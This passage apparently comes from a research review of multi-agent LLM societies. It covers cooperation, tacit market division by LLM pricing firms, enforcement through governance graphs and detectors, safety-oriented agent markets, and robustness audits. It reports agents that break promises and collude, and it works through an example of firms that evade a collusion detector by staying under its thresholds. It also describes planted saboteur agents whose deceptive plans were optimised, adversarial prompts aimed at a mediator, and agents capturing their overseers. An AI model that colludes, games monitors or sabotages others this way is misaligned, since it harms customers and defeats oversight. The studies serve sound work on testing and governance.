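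Agents trained together can also come to depend on one another. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents trained in groups on a shared reward overfit to their fellow players. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, show how much one newcomer can matter. They trained copies of a language model on invented documents about AI users, who mostly exploited others in one version and mostly helped them in another. They then put the resulting agents into the GovSim fishery.

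Five agents without this training kept the fishery going for all twelve months in each of five runs. When an agent trained on the exploitative documents replaced one of them, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and they survived 3.7 months on average. The newcomer took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, while the others took 10 each. It broke its promises to limit its catch in 82 per cent of the months after it had made them. With a newcomer trained on the helpful documents, 14 of 15 groups lasted the year. But groups of only these helpful agents lasted the year in just six of 15 runs, so an agent that does well among other agents may do badly among copies of itself.

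An operator usually cannot retrain other people's agents, and the owners may have trained them to win. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that training each language model on its own reward made the models greedy in three two-player games. In one game, the players divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them, and they can find out which player only by talking. The table shows average rewards per round for agents trained on their own reward ("selfish"), on the sum of both rewards ("cooperative"), and with a method called Advantage Alignment ("reciprocal").

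| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal | Reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Two agents trained to maximise their combined reward get the best results together, but an agent trained this way gets the worst results against a selfish one. Advantage Alignment reinforces actions that help the other player when the agent has recently done better than expected, and discourages such actions when the agent has done worse. The resulting agents give up some of the gains from cooperation but are much harder to exploit. When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish agent against a fixed reciprocal one, the selfish agent learned to cooperate because cooperating earned it the most reward.

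The method is not yet reliable, since two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents. It may also be hard to extend to larger groups. With two players, retaliation hurts only the player who provoked it, but when many agents share a lake, one that retaliates against an overfisher by taking more fish hurts everyone who uses the lake. A larger society would need a way to punish the offender alone, such as the fines in Harvest.

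Selection pressures can also work against cooperative agents, especially in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports an evolutionary simulation of three social dilemmas in which selfish and collectively minded agents competed over many generations. Welfare efficiency was between 57 and 91 per cent in groups of four, depending on the game, but fell to between 4 and 23 per cent in groups of 64, where selfish agents took over. The study leaves open whether developers could prevent this by training their models to favour the common good by default.

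## Changing the outcome through institutions

An operator who cannot retrain the agents can still change the rules they operate under. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace this idea to the *social laws* that Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed in 1995, which are constraints a designer sets in advance to rule out bad outcomes while leaving agents free to choose among the remaining actions. A law requiring every car to pull over to the left would have cleared a path for the ambulance in Hammond and colleagues' driving experiment. From about 2001, *electronic institutions* put such rules into software through which the agents interact. The software defines roles, the messages each role may send at each stage, and the penalties, and it works without access to the agents' internals.

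This older research distinguishes three ways to govern conduct. Suppose five agents share a lake and may each catch ten fish a round. Under *regimentation*, the program rejects any larger catch. Under *enforcement*, an agent can take more, but a monitor may notice and fine the agent. *Meta-governance* changes the rule, for instance by lowering the limit to seven when the stock falls.

Regimentation changes the simulator's rules, which makes it hard to separate aligning the society from aligning the world. If the code enforces a catch limit, agents cannot break it, just as they cannot make the fish breed faster. A good outcome under that limit is weak evidence of how the same agents would treat a lake without it. If the simulation represents a real lake, the result is useful only if somebody could block large catches there too.

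A program can also only block actions that it can detect when an agent attempts them. Theft is easy to detect in a simulated town, but collusion between firms is much harder, because each firm may lawfully sell any quantity and the harm comes from a pattern of sales over many rounds.

### How two firms divide a market

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, put language models in charge of two firms that both sell products A and B. In each round, a firm decides how much of each to make, up to 100 units in total. The price of each product is

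price = 100 − (total quantity sold) / 2

One firm can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and the other has the reverse costs. The agents see past prices, quantities and profits and keep their own notes. They cannot talk to each other, and nobody suggests that they cooperate. In all ten runs reported with these costs, each firm took over the product it could make more cheaply.

By the formula, both firms earn more when they divide the markets. In equilibrium, each firm sells about 47 units of the product that costs it less and 27 of the other, at a price of 63.3, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each sells only the product that costs it less and chooses the most profitable quantity, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800, while customers pay more and buy fewer units. Either firm could earn another 200 in a round by selling 20 units in its rival's market, so the division lasts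 only while neither does.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three markets where both firms used the same model and three where they used different ones. They gave each run a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and how concentrated each market was. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares, which is about 0.54 in the equilibrium above and 1 when one firm has the whole market. A market held by one firm is therefore 86 per cent more concentrated than the equilibrium, and any excess over 80 per cent counts as severe.

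The study compared three conditions. In one, the firms simply pursued profit. In another, each firm's prompt contained a ban on coordinating quantities, dividing markets and restricting output, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring its decisions, but there was no penalty for ignoring the ban.

The remaining condition used a *governance graph*, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, can become warned, fined or suspended, and can return to good standing. Each rule states whom it binds, what it requires, what counts as evidence of a breach and what the consequences are.

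A detector program that uses no language model checks the public sales figures each round. It looks for firms that simultaneously change their quantities in the same direction, quantities that stay very similar for several rounds, high concentration, and high specialisation. If a measure crosses its threshold, the detector opens a case. A second program applies whatever step the graph allows for that case and records it in an append-only log. Fines take 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm sells nothing for several rounds. Two clean rounds earn a credit that lowers a later fine. Before each decision, each firm reads a notice giving its own standing, its rival's standing and advice on how to recover.

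The fines should deter a purely selfish firm if

p × S ≥ gain from colluding

where p is the probability that evidence leads to a sanction and S is what the sanction costs. In the example, colluding gains each firm about 356 a round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 of its 1,800, so it has to fall in at least 57 per cent of the rounds in which the firm colludes. Both sides of the formula must cover the same period. A firm that pays only once every five rounds has gained about 1,780 in the meantime, and it would take almost the full 100 per cent fine to cancel that.

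Each condition had 90 runs:

| | Profit only | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings of models. The written prohibition did not reliably lower it. The mean fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The graph issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs, so it did not work by threat alone.

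A differently worded prohibition might have done better. According to *Sticky Collusion* (2026), earlier research found that even innocuous phrases in a prompt change how much language models collude on prices. The prohibition in the Cournot experiment told firms to choose the quantities that maximised their own profit. A firm that followed that advice might have specialised without regarding it as coordination. The notices under the governance graph were more specific. They advised firms to diversify and gave them their current standing every round. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much of the improvement came from the fines.

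### A detector built for one market

The detector punished firms for concentration and specialisation, and the collusion tier measures the same two things. Firms could therefore improve their score without giving customers a better deal. Suppose each sells 35 units of its cheaper product and 25 of the other. Total sales of each product are again 60 and the price is again 70. But concentration and specialisation are below their equilibrium values, so the run's published score is 0. Each firm earns 1,550, still more than it would by competing. The detector's check for similar quantities might catch them, depending on its threshold.

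Total profits were 16 per cent lower under the graph than with no governance. Fines account for part of the drop, so lower profits do not prove that customers paid less. Comparing prices directly would show whether they did. The researchers chose the penalties in trial runs, then fixed the settings and collected new runs. This guards against settings that did well in the trials by chance, but the final runs used the same kind of market, so they do not test the settings in other kinds.

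Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues expect the ladder of warnings and fines to work elsewhere with a suitable detector. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests this in a barter market of 18 agents. Each agent makes one of three goods and needs the other two, and it can cheat by accepting a trade, taking the goods and delivering nothing. Their detector flags agents that cheat on more than 40 per cent of recent trades, cheat the same partner repeatedly, produce too little or hardly trade. During the 200 rounds, the researchers added programs that always cheat, until these made up 16 of the 34 participants.

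Honest agents gained 1,288 units on average with the graph and 1,209 with communication alone. The ladder evidently operates in another market, but both arrangements were run only once, so the 7 per cent difference could easily be chance. The graph produced the most equal distribution of the eight arrangements tested, with a Gini coefficient of 0.07.

### Arrangements the agents choose

The best result in the barter market, 1,556 units, came from a mediator that the agents designed at the start by proposing rules and voting on them. In each later trade, either side could hand the exchange over to the mediator. If both did, and the mediator completed the trade under its rules, the goods were exchanged at the same time and neither side could cheat. This is regimentation, but only for agents that opt in, and an honest agent loses nothing by opting in.

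Arrangements that required more from the agents worked less well. When agents could pay 1 unit to take 3 from an offender, honest agents gained only 685. Ng and Shen explain that agents left the punishing to others, which is itself a social dilemma. Binding contracts, with a penalty of 6 for a breach, cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717. Agents often rejected contracts or let them lapse, and many that signed broke them anyway.

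The researchers then attacked the mediator with language-model agents whose prompts they improved over six versions. The most damaging version mentioned real trades and added claims about the other party's motives that nobody could check. It reduced honest agents' gains by 13 per cent, but the first, clumsy version raised them by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen attribute the increase to the extra trading that version brought. With one run per version, however, ordinary variation between runs could be as large as the damage they were trying to measure.

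The power to make rules helps agents only if they use it, and the two towns in *Emergence World* that died out had passed no laws. Agents may also refuse the rule they need, as Rehm's agents did when the shrinking lake could feed only four of them.

For some problems, an operator can replace bargaining with a procedure. In a matching market, such as one that assigns pupils to schools, each side ranks the other and a program computes the pairs. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) found that such procedures generally gave more stable and efficient results than letting the agents negotiate freely. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully more often than people had in comparable experiments. However, agents were not always more honest under a procedure that guaranteed they could not gain by lying than under one without that guarantee.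 Theory designed for rational participants is therefore useful in these markets, but the operator still has to test the procedure with the actual agents.

### A planner that learns to tax

People wrote the penalties in the governance graph, but an earlier line of research used a learning program to set the rules. In *The AI Economist* (2021), by Zheng, Trott and colleagues, four or ten agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money, and some earn more from building than others. An agent's utility rises with its money, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with its work. The learning program, called the *planner*, sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each of ten tax years, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the agents.

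The agents' learning problem is nested inside the planner's. Each agent tries to maximise its own utility under the current taxes, while the planner looks for taxes that lead to the best collective outcome once the agents have responded. Zheng and colleagues measured that outcome either as equality multiplied by productivity or as an average of utilities weighted towards poorer agents.

Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in taxes alters what the agents should do, and every change in the agents' behaviour alters which taxes are best. The researchers therefore introduced the costs of work and taxation gradually. They also exposed the agents to highly random taxes before the planner began to optimise, so the agents had already learned to respond to many tax schedules.

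In a simple economy where each agent makes one decision, the planner set nearly the same taxes as a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the house-building world with four agents, it beat that formula by 8 per cent on weighted utility and by 12 per cent on equality times productivity. With ten agents, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent. The formula assumes that agents do not affect one another, but in the house-building world they did. A higher tax that only the best builder paid also lowered the income of the two least skilled agents, because the builder bought less wood and stone from them.

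The agents also learned to avoid tax. Suppose income is untaxed up to 40 coins, taxed at one-half from 40 to 160, and untaxed above 160. An agent that earns 160 in each of two years pays 120 in total. If it earns 290 in one year and 30 in the other, it pays only 60. High earners in the simulation shifted their income between years in this way. The planner's taxes still gave the best results of those compared, because it had chosen them while the agents were learning to avoid tax.

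*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes two limits. The best tax depends on how the designer defines welfare, and the agents can respond only in ways that the simulation allows. If they cannot emigrate or hide income, the planner will not learn to account for those responses.

Trott and colleagues later applied the method to pandemic restrictions and subsidies in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), and described the work as a proof of concept that governments should not use. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play both the workers and the planner, which proposes a new tax schedule only after the workers have had a "tax year" to adapt. Replacing the small networks with language models made the planner easier to question but not clearly better at setting taxes, since it reached about the same welfare as taxes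 based on Saez's formula.

### Who can talk to whom

Taxes and fines change the reward for an action, but an operator can also change which agents meet. In the barter market, honest agents received 1,352 units when agents could see everyone's reputation, cut their links to cheats and request new partners. Only the mediator gave honest agents more. Ng and Shen took the idea from Fu and colleagues (2025), who found that a similar arrangement raised cooperation in public goods games from 19 to 85 per cent.

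Group size also matters. *Sticky Collusion* reports that in earlier experiments, adding sellers reduced collusion among language models, though not steadily. The conformity calculation suggests letting agents form opinions in separate groups before any of them sees an overall majority. The effect of group size on conformity varied between tests, so neither small nor large groups are always safer.

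Cutting contact between agents has drawbacks, since agents that cannot see one another's work may undo it, as happened with the news team in Shen and colleagues' study. It also doesn't guarantee competition. The firms in Lin and colleagues' study divided their markets without exchanging a message, using only the record of past prices and sales.

### A market designed for safety

The most comprehensive proposal combines many of these tools. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence might first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents that together can do what none can do alone. Aligning each agent would then not be enough, so they propose that the agents trade in a market designed to control their collective behaviour.

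Every channel between this market and the outside world would pass through a checkpoint. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Before accepting a high-stakes task, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. Barriers would divide the market, so that an agent that runs code, for example, could reach an agent that holds data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading when activity surged.

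Agents would also pay for the harm they cause others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that is 95 per cent redundant, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. The market would therefore charge a high fee for adding redundant text and a low fee for adding new, verifiable information.

Market design is one of four layers of protection. The others are minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring by people and programs, and outside regulation, including legal liability and insurance. Tomašev and colleagues reason that several layers will catch what any one misses, provided that they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss one attack in ten independently, only one in 10,000 gets past them all, but the figure could be close to one in ten if all four rely on the same language model and therefore miss the same attacks.

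*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) identifies the permeability of an agent market's boundary as the critical variable that designers can control. A sealed market is safer but of little use to anyone outside it, and each opening that makes it useful can also let harm out. Safety checks also cost money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest certificates that would let safer agents charge more.

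Nobody has tested the whole proposed market, but smaller studies support some parts of it. *Sticky Collusion* cites experiments in which forfeitable deposits reduced collusion among embodied agents, and other experiments in which monitoring combined with limits on messages reduced coordination in auctions.

### Missed offences, evasion and capture

Every enforced rule depends on a monitor, but monitors miss things and can misread what they see. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) note that high prices may come from a cartel that punishes cheats or from habit, and that the two call for different remedies. To tell them apart, they copy a running market, force one firm in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare its rival's response with the rival's behaviour in the original. They trained one small language model against a rival that copied its last price,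 and another against a rival that undercut it. Paired with copies of themselves, both models earned nearly full cartel profits. The first ignored price cuts, while the second matched them, though the second model's training produced real enforcement in only four of nine runs.

This test would show whether the firms in the Cournot experiment were enforcing their division of the market. Anyone with a simulator can run it, but a regulator would find it harder because a live market is not as easy to copy as a simulated one.

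Ng and Shen cite a proof by Huang and colleagues (2026) that no mechanism can fully close the gap between self-interested behaviour and the best collective outcome when contracts cannot cover every circumstance. Agents that give some weight to the group's welfare can close it, which is a reason to combine institutions with such agents.

Sanctions also teach agents what to hide. An agent that knows the threshold can stay just below it, so Tomašev and colleagues want the exact triggers to be hidden and to change over time, as in a financial audit. *Institutional AI* proposes a public governance graph, so that regulators can inspect it without seeing inside the agents. An operator can get much of the benefit of both secrecy and openness by publishing the rules and penalties but showing the exact thresholds only to auditors. The notices in the Cournot experiment already named the monitored behaviour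 without giving the numbers. An operator could also make detection partly random, as in the model of antitrust enforcement that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adapts.

The hardest objection concerns the power of whoever writes the rules, sets the thresholds and can switch the system off. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could take control of the system and use it against others. They propose, among other safeguards, several independent overseers with authority to intervene. A log that nobody can rewrite would help expose abuse but cannot stop it, and a program that applies its rules exactly will also apply unjust rules.

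Handing the enforcing power to agents brings its own risk. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had language models play bodies such as a treasury and a parliament under three stylised structures of authority. The labels are theirs and do not describe real countries. A language-model judge looked for abuse of authority or corrupt exchanges, and the table gives the share of runs with at least one case:

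| | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the model, except for models that fail everywhere, but the figures support a more modest conclusion. Structure clearly made a difference for two of these models, but the worst structure was "communist" for GPT-5-mini and "federal" for Claude. With around ten runs in each cell, even that contrast is uncertain. An operator who plans to give agents authority over others should therefore test the structure with the model that will hold that authority, and keep the power to overrule its decisions.

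## Testing whether the result is an artefact

An operator whose society turns out well still has to check that the outcome does not depend on an incidental detail of the set-up, such as the layout of a prompt. Researchers call this check a *robustness audit*. Like the swap test, it changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed, but it focuses on details that should not matter.

### A persona in bullet points

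In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Both players had the same persona, a strategic participant who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times on each of four models.

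With bullets instead of prose, GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often, while DeepSeek V3.2 changed by about 1 point. A follow-up from October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), gives the exact changes from the prose version, in percentage points:

| Model | Bullets | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
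| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the prose and 23.0 per cent with the bullets. Whether a researcher reported a cooperative society or an exploitative one would therefore have depended on which format they used.

The versions do not match word for word. The prose mentions staying competitive in a closing phrase, while the bullets and the table make it a separate instruction. This difference cannot fully explain GPT-5.2's results, because GPT-5.2 barely reacted to the table.

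Other changes had smaller effects on GPT-5.2. Describing the same payoffs in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other player, raised cooperation by 19.3 points, and changing how the prompt presented earlier rounds changed it by at most 6.2 points. The 19.3-point rise is hard to reconcile with the persona comparison, because it requires a starting rate of 80.7 per cent or lower, and the same prose persona cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time in that comparison. The two comparisons seem to have worded the standard game differently, so cooperation may also depend on that wording, which nobody set out to test.

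Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed which layout was the problem. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs, including one that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move. Against these programs, switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average, and switching to the table changed it by 59. An examiner would have worried most about the table, even though it made almost no difference when two agents played each other. Some of this contrast may come from the prompts, because Ye and colleagues told agents facing the programs that their opponent followed a fixed policy, and told agents facing each other that their opponent was a model with the same kind of prompt.

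### An echo chamber, twice

In the May paper's other case study, 100 agents interacted on a social network for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed view on whether governments should regulate advanced AI, saw recent posts from its neighbours, and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. The researchers considered an echo chamber stronger when a larger share of reposts and replies went to agents in the same camp.

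With GPT-5.2, the starting network affected the result. When neighbours were slightly more alike at the start, the same-camp share rose from 46 to 54 per cent, so agents went from talking mostly across camps to talking mostly within them. The share ranged from 69 to 76 per cent depending on which camp held the best-connected positions, so the echo chamber varied in strength but was always present. Showing agents ten posts instead of five raised the share from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. Making agents active more often, or letting them see more rounds of posts, had no significant effect.

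The October results reversed part of this. The longer feed added only 0.6 points for GPT-5.2, which could easily be due to chance, while more frequent activity added 3.2 points and had a significant effect in all four models. Neither paper explains the reversal. The May analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so its feed result may have been a fluke. Audits need to be repeated for this reason, as other experiments do.

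The follow-up also rewrote these agents' personas from bullets to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same kind of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but the share of their replies and reposts directed to other camps rose by 5 percentage points. A metric that counted only posts and replies would not have shown the change.

### Changing the design or changing its wording

Ye and colleagues sort the details worth varying into three levels:

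| Level | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Agent | The underlying model and its settings, the agent's goals and character, its beliefs and reasoning, its memory |
| Interaction | Who acts when, what agents can see and do, how and when a moderator intervenes |
| System | The network, feeds and institutions, the size and mix of the population |

Changing any of these changes the *design* and creates a different society, whereas a change of *wording* describes the same society in another way. It may alter a prompt's layout, word choice or order of instructions, the form in which agents see past events, or the order in which they encounter otherwise identical exchanges. Researchers often overlook changes of wording because the versions mean the same to a human reader.

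If changing a detail of the simulation changes the result, the damage to the claim depends on whether that detail is part of what the claim describes. If echo chambers form only when neighbours start out alike, the claim becomes narrower but may still be true. Ye and colleagues call such a claim *scope-limited*. They call a claim *implementation-sensitive* if it depends on a detail outside its subject, as when cooperation disappears after bullet points are added to the prompt. A claim is *robust* if it survives every change tested, with enough runs to detect a difference, and *inconclusive* if there is too little evidence to tell.

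Someone has to decide which details belong to the claim, and people can disagree about the choice. Ye and colleagues treat how often agents become active as irrelevant to echo chambers, although real people differ in how often they post. Researchers should choose before seeing the results, because afterwards they can excuse almost any sensitivity as a condition of the claim. An operator who plans to deploy the agents needs a stricter rule. If users will write their own personas, some will write them as bullet points, and the society has to turn out acceptably in that case too.

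The more a researcher claims from a simulation, the more thoroughly they should audit it. A researcher who uses it to suggest a hypothesis should at least check that the result does not come from one prompt, one seed or one model. One who claims that a particular mechanism caused the outcome should also vary the agents' design, memory, interaction and environment. Policy advice needs the most thorough audit, particularly when the simulation is open-ended or the stakes are high.

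One objection is that every method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this sensitivity. A harder objection is the number of runs required. Their scheme lists eight kinds of design change and five kinds of wording change. Testing the original and one alternative of each kind on four models, with 30 runs per version on each model, takes 14 × 4 × 30 = 1,680 runs. That would still miss effects that appear only when two details change together. Ye and colleagues suggest concentrating on the details most closely tied to the claim and reporting which ones were not tested.

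### An order of work

An operator can turn this into a checklist:

1. State the claim so that a run can count against it, for example "no agent starves in at least 95 per cent of runs". Set the tolerance now.
2. List the details of the set-up, mark each as design or wording, and decide which ones the claim has to survive.
3. Pick several alternatives for the details most likely to matter. The layout of personas and the underlying model are good places to start, given the results above.
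4. Fix the number of runs for each version, and do not add or drop runs after seeing results.
5. Change one detail at a time, using the same set of seeds for every version. Then combine the changes that did the most damage.
6. Repeat some runs with any questionnaires switched off.
7. Count the unreadable responses in each version.
8. Report every version, including the worst, and narrow the claim to what survived.

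The sixth step is to guard against measurements that alter the outcome. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four. After each round, they privately asked every agent what others typically contribute and what contribution is acceptable, and included its answers in its later prompts. In the basic version of the game, adding these questions raised contributions in all four models tested, by 0.6 to 1.4 units out of 10.

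The seventh matters because the way a program handles responses it cannot parse can affect the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma study, the program retried once and, if that failed, recorded a defection, so a layout that led to unparseable responses would have made the model look selfish.

### Counting runs, not agents

Thirty runs of a society of 100 agents provide 30 observations of its collective outcome, not 3,000, because agents in the same run share a history. If all 100 settle on the same name for something, the hundredth agent adds almost no information, since it was copying the others. The agents in another run might settle on a different name.

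Statisticians express the loss as a *design effect*. If n agents share a run and their results have a correlation of r, the number of agents overstates the evidence by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × r

*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) measured this in groups of eight agents that discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a personality questionnaire before and after. The highest correlation was about 0.13, which gives a factor of 1.91, so 80 agents from ten such runs count as about 42 independent ones. In a bank panic, where nearly everyone does the same thing, the correlation approaches 1 and the 80 agents count as little more than ten.

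The study also found that agents' questionnaire answers shifted more after discussion than without it, even though the questions had nothing to do with budgets. But agents that spent the same effort writing alone showed about three-quarters of the extra shift, and chance could explain the rest. The experiment is better evidence that a long history changes an agent than that other agents change it. Counting by run is right in either case, because a collapse happens once per run, however many agents are in it.

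Runs also have to be independent of one another. Two runs share a history if they start from the same saved society or if their agents can read the same stored memories. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on single runs, and repeats its simulation of a technology forum 30 times with different seeds.

### How many runs rule out a rare collapse

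Suppose an operator completes 30 independent runs and none collapses. If the true probability of collapse is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest value of p that the record leaves open, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty runs without a collapse are compatible with a society that collapses in almost one run in ten. To bring the upper limit on the collapse rate below 1 per cent, the operator needs 299 runs without a collapse, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is less than 0.05.

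| Independent runs, none collapsing | Highest collapse rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of n runs collapses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collapse rate is close to 3/n for large n. A society that collapses in 1 per cent of runs has a 74 per cent chance of not collapsing in any of 30 runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 runs if none collapses, or 473 if the operator planned in advance to allow one collapse. An operator who does 299 runs, sees one collapse and adds more runs until the result passes no longer has 95 per cent confidence.

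These limits apply only to the version tested. Three hundred runs with a persona written in prose don't show how the agents would behave if it were written in bullet points, and earlier runs don't count towards the limits for a new release of the underlying model.

The statistical model checker that Blando and colleagues used on the Schelling model keeps starting runs until its estimate reaches the precision the user set. It stopped after 20 runs, because the average share of contented agents varied little and the researchers had asked for a fairly wide interval. Those 20 runs took about 2 seconds with ordinary agents and 8,917 seconds when only one agent called a language model. At the slower speed, 299 runs would take 37 hours.

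Methods that make failures more common can reduce the number of runs needed. In *importance sampling*, researchers sample from an altered system in which the failure happens often, then weight each result by its probability in the original system relative to the altered one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does this with language models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and generates more continuations of partial texts that seem to be heading towards the failure. Both papers estimate how often failures occur in a single model's output. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as in its infancy.

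The second idea would suit a society whose state the operator can save. Suppose the fish stock in a lake always falls below half before it collapses. If 10 of 100 runs reach that point, and 10 of 100 continuations from those saved states collapse, the estimated rate of collapse is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. But the 100 continuations come from only 10 runs, so they provide less evidence than 100 separate runs would, and the method misses any collapse that doesn't pass through the chosen intermediate point.

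### When a run takes weeks

The towns in *Emergence World* ran for 15 days. Running 299 of them one after another would take more than 12 years, and running them side by side would take just as much computing. An operator who cannot run that many has to rely on tests that answer narrower questions.

*Shorter runs* reveal failures that come early. Thirty runs of 15 days without a collapse give 450 collapse-free days, which is compatible with a daily risk of up to 0.67 per cent. At that upper limit, a collapse within a year would be 91 per cent likely. This calculation also assumes that the daily risk stays constant, whereas Akkil and colleagues built their platform on the premise that drift, coalitions and collapse emerge slowly.

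Another way to cut costs is to replace the language models with cheaper programs that imitate them. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (2026) ran its large-scale experiments with simple programs calibrated to language-model behaviour, at a thousandth of the cost, and kept the language models for finding new scenarios. Such programs make it practical to test many conditions, but they cannot reveal behaviour that was absent from their calibration.

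With *deliberate shocks*, the operator does not have to wait for something to go wrong. The operator can, for example, halve the food supply on the third day or take the bank offline. If the society collapses, the operator has found a real weakness and can look for a repair. Survival is evidence only about that shock at that strength. The test measures the probability of collapse given the shock, so calculating the overall risk also requires a separate estimate of how often such shocks occur.

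*Starting from bad states* tests whether the society can recover, for example when the stock begins at 30 units or most agents begin with the wrong opinion. This can uncover a lasting bad state that ordinary runs seldom reach, but it cannot show how likely the society is to reach it. A state written by hand may also be one that the society would never enter, with agents whose memories do not fit their situation, so states saved from real runs make better starting points.

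*Planted disruptive agents* test how well a society tolerates bad members, as the stubborn agents did for opinions. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) put one uncooperative agent among four in the GovSim resource games. It might be greedy, make false promises, threaten others, punish them, grab resources first or panic. Societies running on GPT-4.1-mini lasted all 12 rounds without this agent but only 5.2 on average with it, and none that included it survived to the end. Societies running on Mistral 7B collapsed after one round either way, so results with a planted agent are informative only when compared with runs without one.

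Better-planned sabotage did much more damage. On a health scale where an undisturbed society scores 100, an agent following a single unchecked plan lowered the score to 51. The score fell to 27 when the researchers rated plans on how well they fitted the intended behaviour, how much the agent could gain, how persuasive they were and how hard they were to detect, then used the best one. A society that withstands clumsy sabotage may therefore still be vulnerable to a better attack, and repeated failed attacks cannot rule this out.

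A game's rules can also determine the result in advance. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), one agent that promised to cooperate and then defected ended coordination, but the game rewarded cooperation only if every agent cooperated. Varying the number of planted agents is a more informative test. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* found that welfare fell for every model as the share of selfish agents in a group grew, at rates that depended on the model and the game.

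After any disturbance, the operator should check what agents do as well as what they say. When Muralidharan and colleagues disrupted their public goods game with adversarial agents, the other agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions. An operator who only asked the agents about their norms would have concluded too soon that the society had recovered.

### What can be proved

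Testing covers only some of the things a society might do. *Formal verification* uses mathematics to cover all of them, and it works well for rules that the simulator enforces. For example, suppose the simulator rejects any agent's catch above 10 units in Rehm's lake, which holds 100 units before it shrinks. The five agents can then take at most 50 units in a round, and the 50 or more that remain grow back to 100. The same is true of every later round, so the lake never runs out.

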